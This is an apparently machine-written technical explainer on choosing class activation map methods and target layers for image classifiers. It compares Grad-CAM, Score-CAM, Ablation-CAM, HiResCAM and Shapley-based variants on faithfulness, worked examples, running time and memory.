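# Choosing a class activation map method and target layer for image classifiers, and how the choice depends on who reads the explanation

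## Class activation maps, target layers and the people who read them

A class activation map (CAM) is a heatmap that shows which regions of an image supported a classifier's output for one class. If a classifier labels a photograph "hen", the map might be bright over the bird's head and dark over the yard behind it. In *Class Activation Mapping in Explainable Computer Vision*, a review of 57 papers that propose or analyse CAM methods, Eshghi, Saadatfar and colleagues (2026) count CAMs among the most widely used visual explanations of image classifiers.

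A class activation map (CAM) is a weighted sum of the grids of numbers that a layer inside the network produces. Whoever makes the map must choose a method for setting the weights and a layer to take the grids from. Both choices affect what the map shows and how much computation it takes, and a choice that suits an engineer looking for a fault may not suit a doctor with a patient waiting.

### From an image to feature maps

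Researchers devised CAMs for convolutional neural networks, which process an image in a sequence of layers. *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (Zeiler and Fergus, 2013) describes the usual steps. A layer slides small filters, learned in training, across its input. Each filter produces a grid of numbers, which are high where the filter's pattern occurs. The layer then sets negative numbers to zero, an operation called ReLU (rectified linear unit), and sometimes shrinks the grid by keeping only the largest number in each small neighbourhood. The resulting grid is called a feature map, or channel, and the next layer takes all the feature maps as input. In Zeiler and Fergus's network, the first layer turned a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels into 96 feature maps of 55 by 55 cells.

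Zeiler and Fergus projected the strongest activations back onto the pixels to find out which patterns activate feature maps at different depths. In the second layer they found corners and coloured edges, and in the third, textures such as mesh and printed text. The fourth layer had feature maps for dogs' faces and birds' legs, and the fifth for whole objects, such as keyboards, in many poses. One map in the fifth layer responded to the grass behind the objects, so even a late feature map need not match the labelled class. *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017) reports the same order, with colours and textures dominating the first two convolutional layers and detectors of parts, objects and scenes more frequent in the fourth and fifth. Both findings support the trend, but they come from networks with only five convolutional layers, so an engineer cannot use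 them to determine where class meaning appears in a much deeper network.

Deeper layers also have coarser grids. ResNet-50, a network of 50 layers, makes a convenient example because its structure is regular and it remains a common test case. Its designers, He, Zhang and colleagues (2015), in *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition*, doubled the number of filters wherever they halved the side of the grid. An image of 224 by 224 pixels passes through four stages:

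| Stage (name in the PyTorch software) | Grid | Feature maps | Distance between neighbouring cells, in image pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| layer1 | 56 × 56 | 256 | 4 |
| layer2 | 28 × 28 | 512 | 8 |
| layer3 | 14 × 14 | 1,024 | 16 |
| layer4 | 7 × 7 | 2,048 | 32 |

After the last stage, the network averages each of the 2,048 feature maps to a single number, a step called global average pooling. One linear layer then combines these averages into 1,000 class scores, one for each class in ImageNet, the photograph collection on which He and colleagues trained the network. A class score, or logit, can be any real number. Finally, the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one.

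The target layer is the layer whose feature maps go into the heatmap. Most people use the last convolutional layer. For ResNet-50, *Advanced Explainable AI for computer vision*, the guide to the widely used pytorch-grad-cam library, lists the final block of layer4 as the common choice. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, based their case for the last convolutional layer on the design of such networks. They expected it to offer the best compromise because its features carry the most class meaning and still have positions in the image, which fully connected layers discard.

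### What one cell covers

Neighbouring cells of the 7 by 7 grid lie 32 pixels apart in the image, but each cell draws on an area much larger than 32 by 32 pixels. A 3 by 3 filter combines a cell with its neighbours, so a cell produced by two such layers draws on 5 by 5 cells of the input, and one produced by three layers draws on 7 by 7. The area grows faster once a layer has a stride, meaning that its filter moves more than one cell at a time and so produces a smaller grid.

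A cell's receptive field is the region of the image that can affect it. Araujo, Norris and Sim (2019), in *Computing Receptive Fields of Convolutional Neural Networks*, give its width as 1 plus a sum over all layers, where each layer's term is (filter width − 1) times the product of the strides of all earlier layers. They obtained 483 pixels for the last grid of ResNet-50. Kim, Choi and colleagues (2021), in *Dead Pixel Test Using Effective Receptive Field*, obtained 427 for the PyTorch version, which is built slightly differently. Both figures exceed the width of the whole image.

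Pixels near the centre of that region influence the cell more because they have more paths through the network to it. Luo, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, showed that this influence follows a bell curve that covers only a fraction of the theoretical field. Kim and colleagues measured the curve for the central cell of ResNet-50's last grid. They computed how strongly each pixel affected the cell's activation, averaged over all channels, and accumulated the positive effects over a set of test photographs. The bell curve they fitted has a standard deviation of about 65 pixels horizontally and 62 vertically. On that fit, only about 4 per cent of the influence on the cell comes from the 32-pixel square it occupies in a heatmap. A bright cell therefore points to evidence in its neighbourhood, and its edge does not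 show the outline of an object or a lesion.

### The general formula and the choices it leaves open

Nearly all CAM methods for convolutional networks share one formula:

heatmap = ReLU( Σₖ wₖ Aₖ )

Here Aₖ is the k-th feature map of the target layer, and wₖ is its channel weight, a single number for how much that map matters to the chosen class. Σₖ adds up the weighted maps cell by cell over all channels, and ReLU again sets negative results to zero. Suppose a layer has two feature maps of three cells each, (4, 2, 0) and (0, 1, 3), with weights of 0.5 and −0.5. The weighted sum is (2, 0.5, −1.5), which becomes (2, 0.5, 0) after ReLU.

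To turn the result into a picture, the software enlarges the small grid to the size of the image by interpolation and rescales the numbers to run from 0 to 1, which makes the example (1, 0.25, 0). It then assigns colours to the numbers and lays them over the image. For the last grid of ResNet-50, the sum runs over 2,048 feature maps but yields only 49 numbers. The smooth contours in the picture come from the interpolation and add no information about the model.

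Each class activation map is computed for one class, so a network with 1,000 class scores can produce 1,000 heatmaps for one photograph. These can differ a great deal. For a picture of a domed building, the map for "dome" may cover the round top, while the map for "palace" covers the flat part below it. The pytorch-grad-cam software uses the class with the highest score unless the user specifies another. The map also depends on whether the calculation starts from the class score or from the probability after softmax. A class's probability can rise because another class's score fell, so a map for a probability mixes evidence for one class with evidence against others. *CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers* (2025) notes that Grad-CAM typically uses the class score.

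The methods differ mainly in how they set the channel weights. Gradient-based methods such as Grad-CAM run the network once from image to output (a forward pass), then compute derivatives of the class score, working back towards the image (a backward pass). Most gradient-free methods, including Score-CAM and Ablation-CAM, rerun the network many times on altered images or activations and measure how the score changes.

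Users can also choose the target layer. Any of ResNet-50's four stages can produce a map, and the library averages the maps if a user names several layers. Vision transformers, a newer kind of classifier, cut the image into patches and represent each patch by a list of numbers, so choosing a layer works differently for them. Methods that weight these lists also count as class activation map methods, according to Eshghi and colleagues.

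Display choices can change what a reader concludes. Selvaraju and colleagues added the ReLU because they wanted only the evidence in favour of a class, and they found that without it the maps sometimes covered other objects as well. The ReLU also hides evidence against the class from the reader. Rescaling gives the brightest cell the value 1 however strong or weak the evidence behind it, so readers cannot compare the colours of two heatmaps to learn which output had more support. The library also offers two kinds of smoothing, which its guide presents as a way to get "nice looking CAMs". They remove noise and centre the bright area on the object, but this does not by itself make the map truer to the model.

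### The original CAM

*Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization* (Zhou, Khosla and colleagues, 2015) introduced the method that gave the family its name. Later papers usually date it to 2016, when it was formally published. The method takes its channel weights directly from the network, so it works only if the last convolutional layer is followed by global average pooling and then a single linear layer that produces the class scores.

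In such a network the score for a class is

score = Σₖ wₖ × (average of Aₖ over all cells),

where wₖ is the weight that the linear layer learned for channel k and this class. Averaging and adding can happen in either order. The same score is therefore the average, over all cells, of

M = Σₖ wₖ Aₖ,

and M is the original CAM. It has no ReLU, and it has a property that few explanations can match: its cells average exactly to the class score, apart from a constant bias term that Zhou and colleagues set to zero. Each cell's value is its literal share of the score. Later methods that apply ReLU give this up, since they drop the negative shares. Even in the original CAM the exact division is among cells and not among pixels, and each cell mixes information from a wide area of the image.

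Several popular networks of the time did not end in the required way, so Zhou and colleagues replaced the final layers of AlexNet, VGGnet and GoogLeNet with a new convolutional layer of 1,024 filters, the pooling step and a linear layer. They then trained the altered networks further on 1.3 million ImageNet photographs. VGGnet's top-answer error rate on the validation images rose from 31.2 to 33.4 per cent. AlexNet's rose from 42.6 to 51.1 per cent, but adding two more convolutional layers reduced it to 44.9 per cent. The procedure also has a drawback for anyone who wants to check an existing product, because the heatmap explains the altered network and not the one that people were using.

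To test how well the maps located objects, Zhou and colleagues drew a box around the largest connected region where the map exceeded 20 per cent of its maximum. They allowed each network five guesses at the class and its box. The altered GoogLeNet, with a last grid of 14 by 14, failed on 43.0 per cent of validation images. The unaltered network, with a grid of 7 by 7, failed on 49.3 per cent, even though it was the better classifier. Zhou and colleagues attributed the difference to the finer grid, which is plausible, but the networks also differed in their final layers and training, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the grid.

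ResNet-50 ends in global average pooling and one linear layer, so the original CAM works on it unchanged, but only at the last convolutional layer. Grad-CAM doesn't require that ending and works at any convolutional layer. At the last convolutional layer of a network like ResNet-50, it gives the same weights as the original CAM up to a constant factor, so the only visible difference between the two maps is Grad-CAM's ReLU.

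### Faithfulness and localization

People who call a heatmap "good" may mean its faithfulness or its localization. Faithfulness is how well the map reflects what the model used, whether or not that matches what a person expects. Localization is how well the map overlaps the object or lesion that people have marked. Selvaraju, Das and colleagues (2016) warn in *Grad-CAM*, a short companion to the main Grad-CAM paper, that faithfulness can also conflict with readability, because a map could describe a model in precise detail and mean nothing to a human reader.

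A case from radiology shows how a class activation map can be faithful to the model without locating the disease. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, gathered 158,323 chest X-rays from three American hospital systems. Pneumonia was present in 34.2 per cent of the images from Mount Sinai Hospital and in 1.2 per cent of those from the National Institutes of Health (NIH). Because these rates differ so much, ranking patients by hospital alone gave an AUC of 0.861 on the combined test images from these two sources. (AUC measures how well a model ranks the sick above the healthy; 0.5 amounts to guessing and 1 is perfect.) A network could therefore score well by recognising the hospital instead of signs of pneumonia.

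Zech and colleagues trained a separate network to identify the hospital system, and it was right for 99.95 per cent of the NIH test images. They then made 7 by 7 maps following the original CAM method. On individual X-rays, the maps highlighted a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the image. The token was good evidence here because the network's task was to identify the hospital system.

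Suppose a pneumonia classifier relied on the same token. A heatmap that highlights the corner of the X-ray would be faithful to the model, but it would fail every localization test because a radiologist would have marked the lung. A heatmap that highlights the lung would pass and hide the classifier's fault. A poor localization score can therefore mean either that the heatmap misrepresents the model or that the model uses the wrong evidence, and readers can't tell which from the score alone.

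The same maps also show how much display choices matter. Zech and colleagues subtracted the other hospitals' scores and the average of the image to make the token stand out. They needed this step because evidence of the hospital system was spread across most of the image. In a sample of 100 NIH images, an average of about 36 of the 49 cells were each enough to identify the hospital system with at least 95 per cent probability. Someone who saw only the finished maps might conclude that covering the token would solve the problem.

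### Four readers

Selvaraju and colleagues argued that explanations should help researchers find a system's failures while it is weaker than humans, and help users place an appropriate degree of trust in it once it performs about as well as humans. Those purposes fit two of the four readers who matter here. The pneumonia classifier with its metal token illustrates what each of the four would want to know.

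The provider is the organisation that develops the system and places it on the market. Its engineers ask whether the model relies on something it should ignore, such as the token. The user, for instance a radiologist, acts on the output and asks whether to believe it for the X-ray on the screen. (EU law has a separate word, "deployer", for the organisation that uses the system.) The affected person is the one the output is about, here the patient, who asks why the system reached this result in their case and whether they have grounds to dispute it. The auditor, such as a regulator or assessment body, checks the system on behalf of others, from inside or outside the organisation, and asks whether the heatmap is sound evidence of what the model used or only looks right.

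## How Grad-CAM, Score-CAM and Ablation-CAM weight a layer's channels

The image and the target layer determine the feature maps, so only the channel weights wₖ are left to choose. Jung and Oh (2021), in *Towards Better Explanations of Class Activation Mapping*, conclude that the heatmap's quality depends on these weights and criticise most methods for setting them by guesswork. Grad-CAM derives the weights from how tiny changes in the activations affect the class score, Score-CAM from the class scores of masked copies of the image, and Ablation-CAM from how deleting one feature map at a time affects the class score.

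### Grad-CAM

Grad-CAM's backward pass computes the derivative of the class score y with respect to every cell of every feature map. This derivative, or gradient, is the rate at which the score would change if the activation in that cell rose slightly. A feature map in the last stage of ResNet-50 has 49 cells and therefore 49 gradients. Selvaraju and colleagues average them into one weight:

wₖ = (1/Z) Σᵢ ∂y/∂Aₖᵢ

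Here Aₖᵢ is the activation of feature map k in cell i, and Z is the number of cells.

Selvaraju and colleagues describe the weight as a partial linearization of the layers after the target layer. Grad-CAM treats those layers as if the score rose in proportion to each activation. Because it averages over cells, it also treats a pattern as equally important wherever it appears in the image. Both assumptions hold exactly for some networks, including ResNet-50 at its last layer, and fail for others.

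Selvaraju and colleagues also tested variants of Grad-CAM on ImageNet's validation images, allowing one guess per image at the class and its bounding box. Standard Grad-CAM failed on 59.65 per cent of images, and removing the final ReLU raised this to 74.98 per cent. Using the largest gradient in each map instead of the average made little difference (59.96 per cent). Using the gradients' absolute values reduced the error to 58.19 per cent, even though this no longer distinguishes evidence for a class from evidence against it. The researchers kept the gradients' signs, and noted that most ImageNet photographs contain only one class, so the test can't fully show whether a map separates one class from another.

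Reversing the sign of every gradient in Grad-CAM produces a map of the regions that lower a class's score, which the ReLU normally hides. Selvaraju and colleagues call this a counterfactual explanation, because removing what is in those regions should make the network more confident of the class.

### Score-CAM

Score-CAM uses no gradients. It turns each feature map into a mask for the image and measures how strongly the network still responds to the class:

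1. Run the network on the image and keep the feature maps of the target layer.
2. Enlarge each feature map to the size of the image and rescale it to run from 0 to 1.
3. Multiply the image by each enlarged map, pixel by pixel. The masked image keeps its content where the map is near 1 and fades to a flat colour where the map is near 0.
4. Run the network on each masked image and record the class score sₖ.
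5. Turn these scores into weights with the softmax function.

As *CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers* describes the method, softmax runs over the channels:

wₖ = exp(sₖ) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ)

Score-CAM needs one masked image per channel, which is 2,048 images for the last convolutional layer of ResNet-50. It computes the channel weights by applying softmax to the scores sₖ of these images. Subtracting a blank image's score from every sₖ would not change the weights, because softmax depends only on the differences between scores.

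Softmax makes every weight positive, so Score-CAM can't count a channel as evidence against the class. Softmax also magnifies differences between scores. If one masked image scores 10 and another 8, the first channel gets 7.4 times the weight of the second. If all the masked images score about the same, each of the 2,048 channels gets a weight close to 1/2,048, and the heatmap approaches the plain average of the feature maps, which is the same for every class.

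### Ablation-CAM

Desai and Ramaswamy (2020), in *Ablation-CAM*, leave the image as it is and change the activations. Their method first records the class score y. It then sets every cell of one feature map to zero, runs the remaining layers again and records the new score yₖ. It restores that map before moving on to the next. The weight is the relative drop in the score:

wₖ = (y − yₖ) / y

A feature map gets a positive weight if removing it lowers the class score, and a negative weight if removing it raises the score. Dividing by the score y scales all the weights equally, so it doesn't affect the heatmap after the software rescales it, unless y is negative. This can happen when someone requests the map of an unlikely class. The division then reverses the sign of every weight, and the heatmap shows the evidence against the class.

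### An example worked by hand

Suppose a target layer has two feature maps of two by two cells. Written row by row, they are A₁ = [4, 0; 0, 0] and A₂ = [0, 0; 4, 8]. As in ResNet-50, the network averages each map and passes the averages to a linear layer. The averages are 1 and 3. If the linear layer has weights of 2 and 1 and no bias term, the class score is

y = 2 × 1 + 1 × 3 = 5.

When one cell of A₁ rises by one unit, the map's average rises by 0.25 and the score rises by 2 × 0.25 = 0.5. The same holds for each of the four cells, so the average gradient, which Grad-CAM uses as the channel's weight, is also 0.5. For A₂, the weight is 1 × 0.25 = 0.25.

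For Ablation-CAM, the score without A₁ is 3, which gives a weight of (5 − 3)/5 = 0.4. The score without A₂ is 2, which gives a weight of 0.6.

| Method | Weight of A₁ | Weight of A₂ | Heatmap | Rescaled to a maximum of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original CAM | 2 | 1 | [8, 0; 4, 8] | [1, 0; 0.5, 1] |
| Grad-CAM | 0.5 | 0.25 | [2, 0; 1, 2] | [1, 0; 0.5, 1] |
| Ablation-CAM | 0.4 | 0.6 | [1.6, 0; 2.4, 4.8] | [0.33, 0; 0.5, 1] |

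In Grad-CAM's heatmap, the top-left and bottom-right cells both have a value of 2, so a reader would conclude that the classifier relied on them equally. Ablation-CAM's heatmap shows the bottom-right cell three times as bright as the top-left one, which would lead a reader to conclude that the classifier relied mainly on the bottom-right.

The two activations contributed equally to the score. The 4 at the top left added 2 × 4/4 = 2 points, and the 8 at the bottom right added 1 × 8/4 = 2 points. Each cell of the Grad-CAM map equals the contribution from its location, and the cells add up to the score of 5.

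Ablation-CAM's cells add up to 8.8, and the mismatch is not only one of scale, because the method counts activation twice. The drop in score after deleting A₂ already reflects how active that map was. The method then multiplies the drop by the same activations, which favours strongly active maps. Dividing each drop by the deleted map's total activation would remove the double count and give Grad-CAM's weights, 2/4 = 0.5 and 3/12 = 0.25.

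In the supplement to their paper, Desai and Ramaswamy (2020) expected Ablation-CAM and Grad-CAM to perform almost alike on ResNet-50, because it has no fully connected layers before its final one. The averages were close, as expected. A network shown only the top 20 per cent of pixels lost 31.0 per cent of its confidence when Ablation-CAM chose the pixels and 31.7 per cent when Grad-CAM did. Individual heatmaps can still differ, as they do in the worked example, which has the same ending as ResNet-50.

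Score-CAM's weights can't be computed from these numbers. Rescaling A₂ would give the mask [0, 0; 0.5, 1], which would blank out the top of the image, dim the bottom left by half and leave the bottom right unchanged. The masked image would then pass through the whole network and produce new activations in both channels, which depend on the image and on the filters in every earlier layer. The mask might alter A₂ or fail to switch off A₁, because each cell draws on a wide area of the image and the border of the mask can also activate filters.

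### Why the ending of the network matters

Grad-CAM's cells added up to the score because the example network ends in global average pooling and one linear layer, as the original CAM requires. If vₖ is the linear layer's weight for channel k, the derivative of the score with respect to any cell of map k is vₖ/Z, because the pooling step divides each activation by Z. Averaging this derivative over the cells leaves it unchanged, so Grad-CAM's weight is vₖ/Z, while the original CAM's is vₖ. All channels share the factor 1/Z, which disappears when the software rescales the map. Selvaraju and colleagues use this argument to prove that Grad-CAM generalises the original CAM.

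Some networks have no pooling step and feed every activation of the last grid into a fully connected layer. Each cell of each feature map then has its own learned weight, so a pattern may count for the class in one position and against it in another. *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks* (Draelos and Carin, 2020) showed that averaging the gradients can produce a misleading map in these networks.

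Grad-CAM weights each channel by its average gradient, so it can drop a channel that produced the entire class score. For example, if the only feature map has two cells with activations (3, 1) and gradients (1, −1), and the score is the sum of each activation times its gradient, then the score is 3 − 1 = 2. The average gradient is zero, so Grad-CAM multiplies the whole map by zero.

HiResCAM, the method that Draelos and Carin propose, skips the averaging. It multiplies each gradient by the activation in the same cell and then adds up the channels:

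heatmapᵢ = ReLU( Σₖ (∂y/∂Aₖᵢ) × Aₖᵢ )

The example becomes (3, −1), and (3, 0) after ReLU. The map now shows where the evidence for the class came from.

Draelos and Carin proved that HiResCAM gives each cell's contribution to the score for every network that ends in a single fully connected layer, provided that the target layer is the last convolutional one. The score of such a network is y = Σₖ Σᵢ vₖᵢ Aₖᵢ + b, where Aₖᵢ is the activation of cell i in map k, vₖᵢ is its learned weight and b is the bias. The gradient of the score with respect to Aₖᵢ is vₖᵢ. HiResCAM multiplies this gradient by the activation, which gives vₖᵢ Aₖᵢ, the same term that appears in the score. Before the ReLU, HiResCAM's cells therefore add up to the score minus the bias, and every cell that raises the score gets a positive value.

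In networks with a pooling step before the linear layer, such as ResNet-50, all gradients within a feature map are equal. HiResCAM, Grad-CAM and the original CAM then produce the same picture at the last layer after the same ReLU and rescaling, so switching to HiResCAM gains nothing. The guarantee does not hold at earlier target layers or in networks such as VGG-16, which ends in three fully connected layers. Draelos and Carin knew of no gradient-based method with a guarantee for every architecture and layer. For sensitive uses they recommend a network that ends in one fully connected layer, so a provider has to consider explanations before training the classifier.

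### Heat where the network takes no evidence

Giving each feature map a single weight can also brighten places that have no influence on the score. Suppose a feature map has activations (2, 6) and the fully connected layer gives them weights of 1 and 0, so the score is 2 and the second cell is irrelevant. Grad-CAM averages the gradients to 0.5 and produces the map (1, 3), which is brightest in the irrelevant cell. In Ablation-CAM, removing the feature map drops the score to zero, so its weight is 1 and the result is (2, 6). The two pictures are identical after rescaling. Score-CAM would produce the same picture, because multiplying (2, 6) by any positive weight keeps its proportions. HiResCAM produces (2, 0), which leaves the irrelevant cell dark.

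Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau (2024), in *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls*, analysed this problem for a small network with one convolutional layer, a pooling step that keeps the largest activation in each neighbourhood, and one linear layer. They cut the connections from the lower half of the feature maps to the linear layer and gave the other weights random values. They proved that, with more than 20 filters, Grad-CAM's expected value is positive wherever the image is not blank, including in the lower half, which doesn't affect the score.

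The proof concerns an untrained network, but the paper also reports positive values in the unused area for a much larger trained network. Grad-CAM++, XGrad-CAM, Score-CAM and Ablation-CAM also apply one weight to a whole feature map. Of the methods the paper lists, only HiResCAM does not. The weakness therefore affects both gradient-based and gradient-free methods.

Draelos and Carin examined how Grad-CAM's averaging changes its maps. They trained variants of two common networks without the pooling step and had 42 online workers compare Grad-CAM and HiResCAM maps for 250 image-class pairs. In 16 of 20 object classes, workers more often judged Grad-CAM's highlighted area to be larger. In most classes, they also found it smoother and more focused on the object. Readers may well prefer such a map, although the extra area came from the averaging and not from the classifier.

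The choice of method can change which part of the body a radiologist sees highlighted. On two chest CT scans, HiResCAM indicated that the model had used the lungs to predict a lung abnormality, while Grad-CAM highlighted the body wall and the heart. Draelos and Carin picked these scans as illustrations, so we cannot infer from them how often the two methods disagree this much.

### Grad-CAM++, XGrad-CAM and Eigen-CAM

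Grad-CAM++ averages only the positive gradients and uses higher-order derivatives to weight each cell. According to *FD-CAM* (2022), it explains images with several target objects more faithfully than Grad-CAM, but the higher-order derivatives can be unstable. Grad-CAM uses channels with negative gradients and Grad-CAM++ leaves them out, so the two can't be exactly equivalent when such channels occur, although Desai and Ramaswamy describe them as equivalent on networks such as ResNet-50.

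XGrad-CAM averages the gradients, weighting each one by its cell's share of the channel's total activation. With activations (2, 6) and gradients (1, 0), the channel's weight is (2/8) × 1 + (6/8) × 0 = 0.25 and its map is (0.5, 1.5). The cells now add up to the score of 2, but most of the heat is still in the irrelevant second cell.

Eigen-CAM needs neither gradients nor class scores. It shows the first principal component of the feature maps, the pattern that accounts for the most variation in them. The result is not class-specific, so a photograph of a dog and a cat gets the same map for "dog" as for "cat". The map can show where the layer is active, but not why the network predicted one class over another.

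### Gradient saturation and the case for gradient-free methods

A gradient measures the effect of a small change, which may say little about how much an activation contributed. Let a and b be the averages of two feature maps, and suppose that the later layers compute

y = 1 − ReLU(1 − a − b).

Suppose a class score rises with a + b until it reaches 1 and then stays there, where a and b are the activations of two feature maps. With a = 3 and b = 0, the score is 1, and a slight change in either activation leaves it at 1. The gradients are therefore zero and Grad-CAM's heatmap is blank, a problem called gradient saturation. Ablation-CAM avoids it here because it compares the scores with and without the first feature map. Removing that map lowers the score from 1 to 0, a relative drop of 1.

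Jung and Oh argue that gradient-based maps can miss the relevant region because of saturation. Desai and Ramaswamy show photographs on which the class outputs of VGG-16 saturate. One contains a horse and a person, and in such pictures Grad-CAM's map for one class also covers the other. They chose the photographs to illustrate the problem, so the examples don't show how common it is.

The saturation argument does not apply to the last layer of ResNet-50 if the map explains the class score. Only averaging and one linear layer separate the feature maps from the score, so the gradients equal the learned weights divided by 49 for every image. Saturation can occur in VGG-16, whose fully connected layers have ReLUs between them, and at earlier target layers in any network.

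It can also occur when someone explains the probability instead of the class score. *CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers* contains a formula for Grad-CAM's map in that case, before the ReLU:

E(probability, c) = p_c Σₖ p_k (E_c − E_k)

Here E_c is the map for the score of class c, p_c is the probability of that class, and the sum runs over all other classes k. Subtracting the other classes' maps can help. For a photograph of a tiger cat and a boxer dog, the map for the tiger cat's score also highlighted the dog, while the map for its probability did not. But if the network is almost certain of class c, all the p_k are tiny and the map for the probability shrinks towards zero. ResNet-18, a smaller relative of ResNet-50, gave one photograph of an axolotl a probability within 10⁻¹⁵ of 1. The map for the class score highlighted the animal, but the map for the probability did not. The paper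 therefore proposes computing the map for the sum of the class score and the logarithm of the probability, which does not vanish when the network is certain.

Deleting one feature map at a time can also miss maps that matter. If a = b = 1 in the saturating network, the score is 1 and stays at 1 when either map is removed, because the other map suffices. Both weights are therefore zero and the heatmap is blank, as with Grad-CAM. A classifier that can recognise a dog by either its face or its legs might partly behave this way.

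Another objection is that gradient-free methods test the network under conditions absent from its training. For example, a training set of whole photographs doesn't contain birds' heads that fade into a flat background. A masked image may get a low score because the mask hid the evidence or because the image is unlike the training data. Eshghi and colleagues list sensitivity to mask design as a recurring weakness of these methods.

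This objection applies most strongly to Score-CAM, because every layer processes the masked image. Ablation-CAM affects only the computation after the target layer. At the last layer of ResNet-50, the objection doesn't apply to Ablation-CAM, because the score is a sum and deleting a feature map removes exactly one term. When several non-linear layers follow the target layer, deletion can create combinations of activations that no real image produces. A feature map of zeros is not unusual on its own, because ReLU produces one whenever a pattern is absent.

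### Dividing the score with Shapley values

The Shapley value is game theory's standard way of sharing credit among players whose contributions overlap. Players join one at a time, and a player's Shapley value is the rise in the joint result when it joins, averaged over all possible orders. In the saturating network with a = b = 1, whichever feature map joins first raises the score from 0 to 1, and the other adds nothing. Each map joins first in half of the orders, so each has a Shapley value of 0.5.

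Shapley values add up to the joint result minus the result with no players. They give equal credit to players who contribute equally and none to players who never contribute. When two games are added together, each player's credit is the sum of their credits in the separate games. Shapley values are the only division of credit that meets all these conditions.

Jung and Oh treat the feature maps as players in a cooperative game and use their Shapley values as channel weights. Calculating these values exactly would require the score for every subset of channels, which is infeasible for a layer with hundreds of channels. They first approximated the values for VGG-16 from randomly drawn orders of the channels. When only the highlighted parts of PASCAL VOC photographs stayed visible, the network's confidence fell by an average of 22.9 per cent with weights from one order and 16.7 per cent with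 weights from 100 orders.

Jung and Oh's practical method, LIFT-CAM, estimates the values in one backward pass. It uses DeepLIFT, which compares each activation with a reference value, here zero, and passes the resulting difference in the score back through the layers. The estimates are exact if the layers after the target layer are linear. Jung and Oh regard Ablation-CAM as a rougher approximation of the same values, because it tests each feature map only with all the others present.

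In the worked example with two maps, the Shapley values are 2 and 3, which correctly divide the score of 5 between the channels. LIFT-CAM then multiplies the feature maps by these values and gets [8, 0; 12, 24]. This is Ablation-CAM's heatmap multiplied by five, and it counts activation twice in the same way. Dividing the score fairly among channels therefore does not divide it fairly among places in the image, which are what the reader of a heatmap looks at.

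*CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers* avoids this problem by treating each cell in the grid as a player, consisting of the activations of all channels at that position. In the worked example, the four Shapley values are 2, 0, 1 and 2, the same as Grad-CAM's heatmap.

When the layers after the target layer are non-linear, the paper replaces them with a linear approximation around the current activations. The Shapley value of a cell is then the sum of gradient times activation over all channels, which is HiResCAM's formula. HiResCAM therefore gives exact Shapley values if everything after the target layer is linear, and otherwise gives the Shapley values of the approximation. The approximation can be poor because it uses the gradient at the full set of activations to predict what happens when many of them are zero. In the saturating network with a = 3, the gradient is zero, so every cell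 gets a value of zero even though the cells together produced the whole score.

The paper's own method, ShapleyCAM, adds a second-order term, which accounts for how the slope changes. This term doesn't correct saturation caused by ReLUs, because the class score of a network such as VGG-16 is made up of linear pieces and has no curvature except at the edges between them. The correction comes only from the logarithm of the probability, which ShapleyCAM includes in the quantity it explains. The standard version also averages its weights over each feature map, as Grad-CAM does, so its cells are Shapley values only when the target layer comes directly before the pooling step. On ResNet-50 at that layer, ShapleyCAM scored 78.77 on a composite quality measure and Grad-CAM scored 78.64, so the second-order term made little difference for this network.

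## Measured running time and memory

On the same graphics card, a Grad-CAM heatmap for ResNet-50 takes a few hundredths of a second and a Score-CAM heatmap takes about four seconds. Score-CAM is slower mostly because it runs the network more times. An engineer can count each method's runs and estimate the memory they need before trying either one.

### Counting passes

Grad-CAM needs one forward and one backward pass, and the backward pass only has to reach the target layer. In ResNet-50, a backward pass to the last stage crosses only the linear layer and the pooling step, which takes very little computation, while a pass to the first stage crosses most of the network. The original CAM needs only the forward pass.

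*Score-CAM* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2019) masks the image with each feature map in turn and runs a forward pass on each masked image. A layer with K channels takes K + 1 passes, including one for the original image. Ablation-CAM also takes K + 1 passes, one with each map deleted and one with all maps intact. The number of channels doubles from each stage of ResNet-50 to the next, so both methods need about eight times as many passes at the last stage as at the first.

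Ablation-CAM's passes can be much shorter than Score-CAM's, because a program can save the target layer's activations once and rerun only the layers that follow. ResNet-50 has 16 blocks of layers, with 3, 4, 6 and 3 in its four stages, and its designers kept the computation per layer roughly constant. If each block takes a sixteenth of the computation in a full pass, deleting the first stage's 256 maps one by one takes as much computation as 256 × 13/16 = 208 full passes, plus the initial pass.

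| Target layer | Channels | Passes if everything reruns | Approximate full passes if Ablation-CAM reuses earlier layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| layer1 | 256 | 257 | 209 |
| layer2 | 512 | 513 | 289 |
| layer3 | 1,024 | 1,025 | 193 |
| layer4 | 2,048 | 2,049 | 1 |

The last row needs only a single forward pass because only an average and a weighted sum follow the last stage. Deleting a feature map there lowers the class score by the map's average times its weight in the linear layer. Both numbers are available after the first forward pass, and dividing their product by the class score gives Ablation-CAM's weight for that map without deleting it.

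### Memory

A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels contains 150,528 numbers, which take 0.6 MB at 32-bit precision (four bytes each). Score-CAM's 2,048 masked copies therefore take 1.23 GB. The first stage of ResNet-50 outputs 802,816 activations per image, or 3.2 MB, so running all the copies at once would add 6.6 GB for that stage's output alone.

Programs therefore send the masked images through the network in batches. With 32 images per batch, the network runs 64 times, and each batch takes 19 MB for the images and 103 MB for the first stage's output. Larger batches usually shorten the total running time because they use more of the card's processors at once, but each batch must fit in the card's memory. If the program creates every masked image in advance and keeps them all on the card, they take 1.23 GB regardless of batch size.

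Ablation-CAM copies activations instead of images. One set of feature maps from the last stage takes 0.4 MB, and 2,048 copies take 822 MB. The total is the same at all four stages because each step to an earlier stage halves both the number of copies and the number of maps in each copy, but quadruples the number of cells in each map. Ablation-CAM can also process the copies in batches.

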